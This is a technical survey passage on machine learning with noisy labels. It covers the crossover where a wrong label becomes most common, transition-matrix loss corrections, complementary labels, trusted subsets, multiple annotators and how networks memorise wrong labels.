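The proof doesn't show how much data a network needs. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) address this in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* with a quantity they call relative signal strength. For an image whose true class is certain, this is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the most common wrong one, or zero if a wrong label is more probable. With n training examples and a signal strength of at least κ for every image, the extra error caused by limited data shrinks roughly as 1/(κ√n). Zhu and colleagues also prove that,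 in the worst case, no method can do much better from the noisy labels alone.

For uniform noise at a ratio of α, κ equals 1/(1 + α), so the total number of labels needed grows as (1 + α)², as in the calculations above.

On images where a wrong label is the most common one, κ is zero and more data doesn't remove the error. If an annotator labels every poodle a cat, the network will still misclassify poodles however many dogs it is trained on.

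Label noise changes the most likely class more easily when an image's true class is uncertain. Suppose a sloppy digit has a 55% chance of being a 1 and a 45% chance of being a 7, and annotators record a fifth of all 1s as 7s. The digit then has a 44% chance of being labelled 1 and a 56% chance of being labelled 7, so the most likely class changes. Zhu and colleagues prove that only uniform noise preserves the most likely class for every possible mix of true class probabilities. If every image has one certain class, the correct label only has to be the most common one for each image.

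### Tests beyond the crossover

Zhu and colleagues also ran the experiment that Rolnick and colleagues had left out, raising the noise until the correct label was no longer the most common. They changed a growing share of the labels to random wrong classes and trained two kinds of classifier on them. For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. For CIFAR-10, they trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels. DINOv2 itself was not trained on the noisy labels.

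| Labels that are wrong | Share of the correct label | Share of each wrong label | Convolutional network, MNIST | Linear classifier on DINOv2 features, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 7.8% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| 85% | 15% | 9.4% | 84.9% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 10.6% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

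Both classifiers lost some accuracy before the crossover, fell to chance when 90% of the labels were wrong, and did far worse than chance beyond that. When 95% are wrong, the correct class is the rarest label, so a network trained to predict the labels almost never predicts it. The labels still carry information about the correct class, which other methods can recover. A simple two-class model showed the same reversal, with accuracy falling from 89% with 40% of the labels wrong to 65% with 50% wrong and 20% with 55% wrong.

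The decline just before the crossover agrees only roughly with the dataset sizes that Rolnick and colleagues measured. Having 85% of the 60,000 MNIST labels wrong is equivalent to a noise ratio of 17 with about 3,300 clean labels. In their measurements, a network needed 200 clean labels per unit of noise ratio to reach 90% accuracy, which would be 3,400 here, and the network that Zhu and colleagues trained scored 85%. At 80% wrong labels, the same network had about four times as many clean labels as it should have needed for 90%, yet it scored only 91%. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues kept the same learning rate throughout, while Rolnick and colleagues picked the best one for each noise level.

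Human labelling errors fall between uniform and fully concentrated. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, and in its noisiest set 40% of the labels are wrong. Trained on these labels, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features still reached 95.7% accuracy on the clean test set. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label is more likely than the correct one for at most about 4% of the images. If that is right, most of the errors are scattered enough that the correct label remains the most likely.

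### Tests on language models

Several tests from 2026 apply label noise to language models, but most use too little noise to reach the crossover. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on three older models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative with some of the labels flipped.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
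| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with clean ones, so differences of a few points probably mean little. But with 40% flipped, all three models lost at least nine points, even though correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones 60 to 40. The largest model lost the least, as in the image experiments, but size may not be the reason, because the models also differ in design and only GPT-2 had all its weights retrained.

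*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares errors spread uniformly across the wrong options with errors that favour one of them. Khan and Misri trained a text classifier with about 395 million weights on 2,818 short messages, for tasks such as routing a support request to the right department. With clean labels, it chose the right option 86.9% of the time. Uniform errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, while 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and 40% by 8.7 points. Changing 20% of the labels to the option that the model already confused most with the correct one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. This was more than twice the drop from the same number of uniform errors, even though the correct label was still four times as common as its rival.

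Khan and Misri also estimated how many clean examples would give the same accuracy as their 2,818 examples with 20% of the labels wrong. When the errors were spread across the other classes, the estimate was about 1,100, or 39%. When each class's errors all went to one rival class, it was about 455, or 16%. Each class then has only two possible labels, so the two-class formula would predict 36%, a smaller loss than the one estimated. But each estimate comes from a single training run and a fitted curve.

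The model's confidence fell more than its accuracy. With 40% uniform errors, it was right 78% of the time but gave its chosen option an average probability of 54%. We would expect this if its outputs follow the mix of labels, but Khan and Misri note that they also adjusted the model's probabilities using some of the corrupted data.

Unlike uniform errors, errors aimed at a confusable rival all name the same class, and that class resembles the correct one. Khan and Misri didn't test these two differences separately. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) suggests that much of the harm comes from the errors all naming the same class, though its evidence is from a model that receives labelled examples along with each question rather than training on them. Giving all the wrong examples the same label did 13.2 points more harm than spreading them over several classes. Changing an example's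 label also did 13.1 points more harm than deleting the example, because a wrong label both removes evidence for the correct class and adds evidence for a rival.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a test exactly at the crossover, with small language models trained on text in which half the answers to a set of problems were correct and half were false. When a single consistent rule produced all the false answers, a model with 3.5 million weights preferred the correct answer in 47% of cases, and larger models did no better than chance. When two different rules produced the false answers, the small model preferred the correct one in 79% of cases, and with three rules in 83%. The total number of false answers stayed the same, but the additional rules divided them among different wrong answers. With two rules, the correct answers still received only about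 48% of the total probability, so the split would have barely improved accuracy if answers had been sampled from the model.

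## Recovering the correct class when a wrong label is more common

Zhu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 95% of the labels wrong, and it picked the correct digit only 0.1% of the time. Someone could have done far better with the same data by choosing the least common label for each kind of image, but they would have needed to know how the labels had gone wrong, which can't be learned from the labels alone.

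### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose annotators label 100 very similar images, 40 as "1" and 60 as "7". The images may all be 1s that the annotators misread 60% of the time, or all 7s that they misread 40% of the time. Both explanations predict the same labels, so no learner can tell from the labels which one is true. Statisticians say that the correct class is not identifiable. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the 40 to 60 split, which both explanations predict.

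A learner therefore needs an assumption or outside information. Ordinary training with top-1 prediction amounts to assuming that the most common label is correct. The alternatives below replace that assumption with knowledge of the annotators' habits, correct labels for a few images, or several labels per image.

### What a known transition matrix adds

Take three classes and annotators with the following transition matrix.

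| Correct class | Recorded as A | Recorded as B | Recorded as C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Most images of class A have the label B, so an ordinary network predicts B for images of both classes. But it gives the label A a probability of 0.3 on images of class A and 0.1 on images of class B.

Let p be the probabilities of the correct classes for an image and r its noisy label distribution. Since r is the weighted sum of the rows,

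r_A = 0.3·p_A + 0.1·p_B + 0.1·p_C

r_C = 0.1·p_A + 0.1·p_B + 0.8·p_C

The three class probabilities add up to one, so these equations simplify to r_A = 0.1 + 0.2·p_A and r_C = 0.1 + 0.7·p_C. Solving them gives

p_A = (r_A − 0.1)/0.2, p_C = (r_C − 0.1)/0.7, p_B = 1 − p_A − p_C

For an image with label probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, p_A = 1 and p_B = p_C = 0. The image belongs to class A, although twice as many annotators would label it B as A. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains that, for any number of classes, the same calculation is done by multiplying the noisy probabilities by the inverse of the matrix.

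The matrix must have an inverse. If the rows for A and B were identical, annotators would label both classes the same way, and the labels could not be used to tell the classes apart. Even with an inverse, small errors grow. In this example, an error of 0.02 in r_A becomes an error of 0.1 in p_A.

### Correcting the loss

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) built this correction into the loss function for two classes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended it to neural networks with many classes and compared two versions, called backward and forward correction.

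Backward correction replaces the loss for the recorded label with a weighted sum of the losses for all labels. The weights come from the inverse matrix, which is shown below for the example.

| Recorded label | Weight on the loss for A | Weight on the loss for B | Weight on the loss for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.50 | −3.36 | −0.14 |
| B | −0.50 | 1.64 | −0.14 |
| C | −0.50 | 0.21 | 1.29 |

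An image of class A gets the labels A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average weight on the loss for A is 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and the average weights on the other two losses are zero. The average loss is therefore the same as if every label were correct. But some of the weights are negative, so the loss on a single example can fall without limit. If the recorded label is A, for instance, the network can keep lowering the loss by pushing its probability for B towards zero.

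Forward correction changes the prediction instead. The network outputs probabilities p for the correct class, and the matrix converts them into probabilities for the recorded label. If the recorded label is y, the loss is

−log Σⱼ pⱼ·Tⱼᵧ

If the network gives A a probability of 1 on an image of class A, the matrix converts this into label probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. These match how often annotators give each label to such images, so the average loss is at its lowest. After training, the user drops the matrix and reads the answer "A" directly from the network. Forward correction doesn't use the matrix's inverse during training, but its guarantee holds only if the matrix is invertible.

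Patrini and colleagues tested both versions with 60% of the labels flipped in the affected classes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they flipped labels in five of the ten classes, for example relabelling some 2s as 7s and some trucks as cars. On CIFAR-100, they flipped labels in every class to the next class in its group of five similar classes. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels.

| Dataset | Clean training labels | Noisy, no correction | Backward, known matrix | Forward, known matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
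| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix, forward correction recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, even though a wrong label was the most common in every corrupted class. Backward correction has an equally good guarantee for unlimited data, so Patrini and colleagues suspect that it did worse because of numerical problems or because the altered loss is harder to minimise.

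### Flipping two classes at 30%, 50% and 70%

With two classes and the same flip rate δ for both, the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues is

[(1 − δ)·(loss for the recorded label) − δ·(loss for the other label)] / (1 − 2δ)

The table applies this formula to 1s and 7s. The last column uses the earlier rule that a noisy label is worth (1 − 2δ)² clean ones.

| Flip rate | Labels on images of a 1 | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the other label | Value of each label |
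| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 70% "1", 30% "7" | 1.75 | −0.75 | 16% of a clean one |
| 50% | 50% "1", 50% "7" | undefined | undefined | none |
| 70% | 30% "1", 70% "7" | −0.75 | 1.75 | 16% of a clean one |

At a 50% flip rate, annotators give 1s and 7s the same mix of labels, so the labels contain no information about the class. At 70%, the labels are informative again, but the wrong label is more common than the correct one. The two weights are the same as at 30% but swapped, which has the same effect as reversing every label and then correcting for 30% flips. Close to 50%, the correction is possible in principle but very unstable. At 49%, for example, the weights are 25.5 and −24.5. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) identifies this instability as a practical limit of the method.

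Recovering the correct class requires knowing whether the flip rate is above or below 50%. A dataset of 1s and 7s with 70% of its labels flipped looks exactly like one with 30% flipped in which the true classes are swapped. Natarajan and colleagues rule out this ambiguity by assuming that the flip rates of the two classes add up to less than one.

That assumption still allows a wrong label to be the most common one for one of the classes. Suppose annotators label 60% of 1s as 7s but never label a 7 as a 1. The flip rates add up to 0.6. Natarajan and colleagues show that in such cases it is enough to move the threshold for answering "1" from 0.5 to

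(1 − ρ₁ + ρ₇)/2

where ρ₁ and ρ₇ are the flip rates for 1s and 7s. Here the threshold is 0.2. A network that reproduces the label mix gives the label "1" a probability of 0.4 on 1s and zero on 7s, so the new threshold separates them perfectly.

### Labels that are always wrong

A complementary label names a class that the image does not belong to, so it would always be wrong as an ordinary label. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) proposed collecting such labels because ruling out one class is easier than finding the correct one in a long list. A website could, for example, show annotators a picture and a random class, ask whether they match, and record each "no" as a complementary label.

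If all K − 1 wrong classes are equally likely, the transition matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1/(K − 1) everywhere else. The probability that class k appears as a label is then

rₖ = (1 − pₖ)/(K − 1), so pₖ = 1 − (K − 1)·rₖ

A complementary label names a class that an image does not belong to, so if the image certainly belongs to one class, that class is the only one that annotators never record. With two classes, a complementary label is as good as an ordinary one, because if the classes are 1 and 7, "not a 1" means "7". With more classes, each label rules out a smaller share of them. Suppose a learner treats similar images as one group and waits until every class but one has appeared. To have a 97% chance of seeing every wrong class, it needs 6 labels for the group when there are three classes and 48 when there are ten.

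Ishida and colleagues proved that complementary labels give an unbiased estimate of the ordinary loss for certain loss functions, and that the error due to limited data shrinks as 1/√n for n labels. They trained linear classifiers on MNIST, with 500 training images per digit. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits, 87% to 88% with five, and 56% to 59% with all ten. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to any loss function.

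This works only if the learner knows how annotators choose the wrong class. If they mostly rule out the same few classes, several others may never appear as labels. In *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier methods either assumed a uniform choice or used correctly labelled examples to estimate the matrix. In practice, the choice may not be uniform and such examples may not be available. Their method makes a different assumption about how annotators select the classes they rule out.

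### Estimating the matrix from noisy labels

In practice the matrix is usually unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by first training a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they then find the image for which the network gives that class's label the highest probability, and use the network's output for that image as the class's row in the matrix.

The method assumes that each class has at least one image that certainly belongs to it, which other papers call an anchor point. It also assumes that the network has learned the noisy label probabilities accurately, which is not true if the network has memorised individual labels. Without anchor points, the noise is hard to separate from real ambiguity. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that many combinations of matrix and class probabilities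 can produce the same noisy labels. Its method chooses the combination with the "cleanest" class probabilities, and anchor points guarantee that only one combination is the cleanest.

Recovering the correct class also requires that the image most likely to have a given label belong to that label's class. This can be true even if most labels in a class are wrong. In the three-class example, annotators give the label A to 30% of A images but only 10% of the others, so the image most likely to be labelled A is an A. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) makes the same assumption, that each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

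*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) instead assumes that the correct label is the most common one in every class, which rules out the example. According to the paper, without an assumption of this kind there may be K! solutions for K classes, one for each order of the matrix's rows. That is six solutions for three classes and about 3.6 million for ten.

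This ambiguity probably explains why the estimated matrix failed on CIFAR-100. Beavers and dolphins, for example, belong to the same group of similar classes. If 60% of beavers get the label "dolphin" while only 40% of dolphins keep it, a beaver is the image most likely to be labelled "dolphin". The labels would be the same if the beavers were really dolphins and annotators had mislabelled 40% of them. Patrini and colleagues' suggestion that the dataset has too few images per class for a good estimate can't be the whole explanation, because with 20% flips the estimated matrix gave an accuracy of 64.2%, not far below the 68.1% with the true matrix.

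### A small set of trusted labels

A few correct labels resolve the ambiguity. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, also begin by training a network on the noisy labels. They then run it on a small set of images with trusted labels and average its output probabilities over the images in each class, which gives that class's row of the matrix. They then train a new network, using forward correction on the noisy labels and ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted ones.

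They varied the noise from 0% to 100% in eleven steps and measured the area under the curve of test errors, which is roughly the average error rate. The table shows the results with 5% of the labels trusted, or 2,500 images in each dataset.

| Dataset and noise | Trusted labels only | All labels, no correction | Forward, matrix from noisy labels | Matrix from trusted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
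| CIFAR-10, uniform | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, flips to one class | 39.6% | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, flips to one class | 82.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% |

For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, using the trusted labels to estimate the matrix was hardly better than using noisy labels alone. The trusted labels helped much more when the errors in each class all went to one other class, in which case a wrong label becomes the most common one once more than half of the class's labels are wrong. There were far too few trusted images to train a good classifier on them alone, but estimating a matrix takes less data because it has many fewer unknowns than a network. In one test on CIFAR-100, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one lowered the average error by only about one percentage point.

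Counting the network's top-1 predictions instead of averaging its probabilities would fail in the three-class example. The network would predict "B" for every A and B image, so the rows for A and B would be identical and the matrix would have no inverse. Hendrycks and colleagues found that matrices based on such counts were strongly biased.

A trusted set helps less when the correct class is already the most common label. In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues took labels for CIFAR-10 from a weak classifier, sampling its answers so that 40% were correct. A network trained on these labels without correction had an error rate of 28.3%. Trusting 1% of the labels and correcting the rest reduced it to 26.9%.

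The gain from a matrix was also small on Clothing1M, a million product photographs with labels from online shops. About 50,000 of the images also have labels checked by people, and Patrini and colleagues used these to estimate the matrix. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Further training on the checked labels raised it to 80.4%.

### Errors that depend on the input

One likely reason for the small gain is that real errors vary within a class. In the example of the long-upstroke 1s, the matrix gives every 1 the same 20% chance of being labelled "7". But long-upstroke 1s are always labelled "7", so applying the inverse matrix wrongly gives a probability of 1 that they are 7s. The other 1s are always labelled "1", and for them the result is impossible probabilities of 1.25 for "1" and −0.25 for "7".

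Each kind of image would need its own matrix, and the labels can't determine it. Im and Grigas (2023) prove this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* by constructing two cases that produce the same labels. To illustrate their construction, suppose a dataset contains clear 1s, clear 7s and sloppy digits. In the first case, two thirds of the sloppy digits are 1s, and annotators misread a quarter of those 1s as 7s. In the second, only a third are 1s, and annotators misread a quarter of the sloppy 7s as 1s. Half of the sloppy digits are labelled "1" in both cases, but the best answer for a sloppy digit is "1" in the first and "7" in the second. The clear digits are anchor points, but they can't be used to tell the cases apart because annotators make different errors on them than on sloppy digits.

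Im and Grigas show that if an image's two flip rates can add up to as much as ρ, every method has a worst-case expected extra error of at least ρ/16, however many noisy labels it uses. For ρ = 0.5, that is about 3 percentage points. They conclude that, without further assumptions, no correction can do much better than ordinary training in the worst case.

Zhu and colleagues relate the unavoidable error to the share ε of images on which the correct label isn't the most common one. With K classes, the worst-case extra error is at least (1 − 1/K)·ε, which is the error that random guessing on those images would add. If ε were 4%, their upper estimate for the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, the bound would be 3.6 percentage points.

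These are worst cases, and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* notes that a single matrix has worked well in practice even when errors may vary between inputs. Trusted labels can also help directly if they include some of the images that annotators get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on their trusted labels partly for this reason, although most of their improvement came from the matrix.

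### Several annotators per image

The simplest way to combine several labels for an image is a majority vote. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that training on such votes can succeed where training on the individual labels fails. Even with unlimited individual labels, some loss functions lead to a poor classifier, and so can a model that is too simple for the data. Training on the majority label can still reach the best classifier as the number of votes per image grows. For ranking three or more items, they also show that no convex loss is guaranteed to find the right order from single comparisons, but a squared loss on the combined comparisons is guaranteed to find it if there are at least as many comparisons per input as items.

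"Best" here means best at predicting the recorded labels. A majority vote favours the most common label, so it is right less often than a single annotator if that label is wrong. When each annotator independently has a 40% chance of reading a 1 correctly, the majority is right only 25% of the time with 11 annotators and 2% with 101.

The same votes are much more useful when each annotator's transition matrix is known. Suppose annotators read 60% of 1s as 7s but never read a 7 as a 1. The majority of five votes is then correct for only 32% of 1s. But a single vote for "1" proves that the image is a 1, and 92% of 1s get at least one such vote out of five. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* applies this idea in training. It weights the loss for each class by the probability of that class, given the votes and the annotators' estimated matrices.

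Researchers can also work out the error rates by collecting several labels per image. For two classes and images of one kind, the three unknowns are the share of 1s and the error rate for each digit. Two labels per image give two independent facts: how often one label is "7" and how often both are. A third label adds how often all three are "7", so there are as many equations as unknowns. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof by Liu and collaborators that three independent labels are enough to determine a separate matrix for each input, while two are not. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) adapts the underlying theorem to images with several tags, where correlations between the tags provide the extra information.

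The theorem determines the matrix only up to a swap of the class names, so the learner still has to know which group is the 1s. The theorem also requires that images of the same kind include both classes. If they are all 1s, the votes are independent, and a 40 to 60 split again has two explanations.

Annotators who share a misconception also violate the assumption that their errors are independent. If they all read a long upstroke as a 7, they will vote unanimously for "7" on every image that has one, just as they would for a real 7.

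## How networks memorise wrong labels in a finite dataset

Most of the corrections above assume that the network outputs the noisy label distribution. It does this only while it treats each mislabelled image like the other images of its kind. With enough weights and many passes through the same data, it can memorise each image's wrong label, and its predictions on new images usually get worse.

### Fixed labels, redrawn labels and soft targets

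Suppose again that annotators label a fifth of the 1s as 7s. During training, each image of a 1 can keep one recorded label throughout, get a newly drawn label at every step, or have the average label as its target, with 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7".

| Targets for images of a 1 | Lowest average loss | Output with that loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed label per image, a fifth of them "7" | 0 | The recorded label of each image, with certainty |
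| A new label at every step, "7" with probability 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7" on every image |
| A soft target of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7" on every image |

The loss floor of 0.50 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms) is the entropy of the label, −0.8·log 0.8 − 0.2·log 0.2. Fixed labels have no such floor if no two images are identical.

Once a network outputs 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7", the pushes from redrawn labels cancel on average, and the soft target doesn't push the scores. But if an image of a 1 has the fixed label 7, the label pushes the score for "7" up with a strength of 0.8 at that output. Every further pass through the data pushes the score up again, so the output keeps moving towards "7".

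A network that has fitted the fixed labels does badly on a new set of labels for the same images. If it gives each recorded label a probability of 0.99, its training loss is 0.01. But a second annotator with the same error rate would agree with the first on only 68% of the images, so the network's average loss on the second set of labels would be 1.48. A network that gives the correct class 0.8 and the other class 0.2 for every image has a loss of 0.50 on both sets.

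A training loss below the floor is therefore a sign of memorisation. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* with a network that predicts a number. The correct answer was always 1, but they added random noise to every training target. Training and test error fell together at first. Once the training error dropped below that of the best possible predictor, the test error rose for the rest of training.

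### Networks can fit completely random labels

The best-known demonstration of memorisation is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, so there was no general pattern to learn, and trained several standard networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted between 99.3% and 100% of the random labels, but their test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

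Training on random labels took only a few times longer than training on correct ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the loss is slow to fall at first, but the labels stay the same from pass to pass, so the network starts to fit them after it has seen the training set several times. The networks fitted random labels on images of pure static sooner than on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that static images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

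They also prove that memorisation doesn't require an especially large network. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, that is 120,784 weights, and even small modern networks have more. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training does find them in the experiments.

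*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these results were a problem for learning theory. The classical explanation for good test accuracy was that a learning method can represent only fairly simple rules. Such a method would make many training errors on random labels, but the networks made almost none. The same networks learn general patterns from correct labels, so something other than limited capacity must favour those patterns.

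Common regularisation methods didn't reliably prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels when trained with them. However, one of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks failed to fit random labels when its training included a penalty on large weights.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Rolnick and colleagues saw much less damage, probably because they repeated images with conflicting labels, which made memorisation difficult.

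### General patterns usually come first

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. The digit example, with 100 images of a 1, 20 of them labelled 7, suggests why. While the network still gives each digit a probability of 0.1, the 80 correct labels push the score of "1" up with a total strength of 72, and the 20 wrong labels push it down with a strength of 2. The wrong labels push the score of "7" up with a strength of 18, and the correct labels push it down with a strength of 8. The images share the features that make them look like 1s, so the pushes on those features add up, and the network quickly learns to answer "1".

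Once the output reaches 0.8 and 0.2, the pushes balance, and the shared features can't reduce the loss below 0.50. To reduce it further, the network has to use details that set the mislabelled images apart, such as a stray pixel. Each such detail helps with only one image or a few, so this takes longer.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) tracks the change from one phase to the other by dividing a network's predictions on mislabelled training images into three groups: the correct class, the recorded wrong class (memorised), and any other class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) use the same division in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They changed between 20% and 80% of the MNIST labels to random wrong digits, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 epochs (passes through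 the training set). The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Labels that are wrong | Mislabelled images given the correct digit at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels were memorised | Wrong labels memorised at epoch 200 | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 18 | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 20 | 98.0% | 65.9% |
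| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 21 | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 23 | 96.2% | 20.0% |

By epoch 5, the network had seen each wrong label five times, but it still gave the correct digit for most of the mislabelled images and the recorded wrong digit for at most 3% of them. Test accuracy was highest between epochs 3 and 6. The network started memorising the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12, and test accuracy fell as it memorised more of them. Some images went through an intermediate stage in which the network gave neither the correct nor the recorded digit. With 80% noise, this was true of 36% of the mislabelled images around epoch 16, but only 3% by the end.

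A network's answer can match a wrong label even if the network hasn't memorised that label. In another test, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit. After one epoch, the network's answers matched the wrong label on 21% of the mislabelled images. About 19% would have matched even if the answers had not depended on which images were mislabelled, because the network called many 1s "2" whatever their recorded label.

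Baygorrea and Gomes therefore also measured how much information a prediction gives about an image's recorded label once the correct digit is known. This rose on the training images as memorisation progressed but stayed near zero on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels. The network had learned the errors in its training set and couldn't predict new ones.

### When wrong labels come first

In some experiments, the order is reversed. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is larger than 112. The networks saw half of all possible pairs, some with random wrong answers. In the first epochs, their accuracy rose faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. The difference was not large, but it appeared with several training algorithms and in both small and large networks. It was clearer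 when fewer labels were wrong.

The task is probably part of the explanation. Two handwritten 1s look alike and have the same label, whereas 3 + 4 and 3 + 5 look alike but have different answers. Until a network finds the rule, learning one correct answer does little to help it learn another, so it loses the usual tendency to learn correct labels first. In a related phenomenon called grokking, networks memorise the whole training set for such a task and learn the general rule only much later.

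The task can't fully explain the reversed order, because Liu and Lu also report it for a three-layer network on MNIST. In both cases, they used the whole training set for every update. They argue that, under these conditions, a wrongly labelled example can affect an update more than a correctly labelled one. Baygorrea and Gomes found the usual order on MNIST with batches of 256 images, which suggests that batch size matters, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

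### The correct answer can survive inside the network

A network that has memorised a wrong label may still compute the correct answer internally. In networks that have learned modular addition, each hidden unit's weights rise and fall in a wave as the input number increases. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights and discarded the rest. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy, while the discarded part mostly reproduced the wrong labels. The unfiltered network gave poor answers because the memorised labels overrode the addition rule it had learned.

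This method requires knowing in advance what a solution to modular addition looks like. Liu and Lu also tried a more general method that sorts whole units into those that carry the rule and those that store wrong labels. It improved test accuracy less because most units did some of both.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the same coexistence in small language models. They trained transformers on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random wrong sum. By step 4,000, a four-layer model gave the correct answer to almost all of the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to give the memorised wrong answers instead. By the end of training, it gave nearly all the training answers, right and wrong, and still solved almost all new problems.

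They then read off the first digit of the answer that each layer would give if it were the last. On the mislabelled problems, layer 2 gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. Layer 3 gave the correct digit close to 0% of the time and the memorised digit close to 100% of the time. The model had apparently computed at least part of the correct sum before replacing it with the memorised one.

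In a second task, even memorised answers depended on the general computation. The questions had the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", so the model had to work out who Adam's mentor was before it could find the correct answer. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also became noticeably worse at giving the memorised wrong answers, even though it could have linked the question directly to the recorded name.

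These models are tiny, and at most 10% of their training labels were wrong. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse with enough noise. In the image experiments, generalisation was already much worse at 20% noise.

### A fully fitted network behaves like a sampler

Chen and colleagues found that a fully fitted network classifies new images correctly about as often as its training labels are correct, and Baygorrea and Gomes measured final test accuracies that follow the same pattern. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found a more detailed match in *Distributional Generalization*. They sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects and labelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all labels wrong. They then trained a large network until it fitted every training label.

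On test images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and made few mistakes on other animals. It had reproduced both the rate of the label errors and their concentration on cats, even though none of its training labels was "cat". The most common label for a cat was still "animal", so a network that had learned the most common label for each kind of image would have made almost no errors on cats.

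Nakkiran and Bansal compare such a network to a sampler, which draws its answers at random from the noisy label distribution. The network's top-1 prediction for a given cat is always the same, but across many cats the predictions have the same mix as the training labels. One explanation is that a new cat is sometimes most similar to a mislabelled one. Nakkiran and Bansal prove their claim for the classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example.

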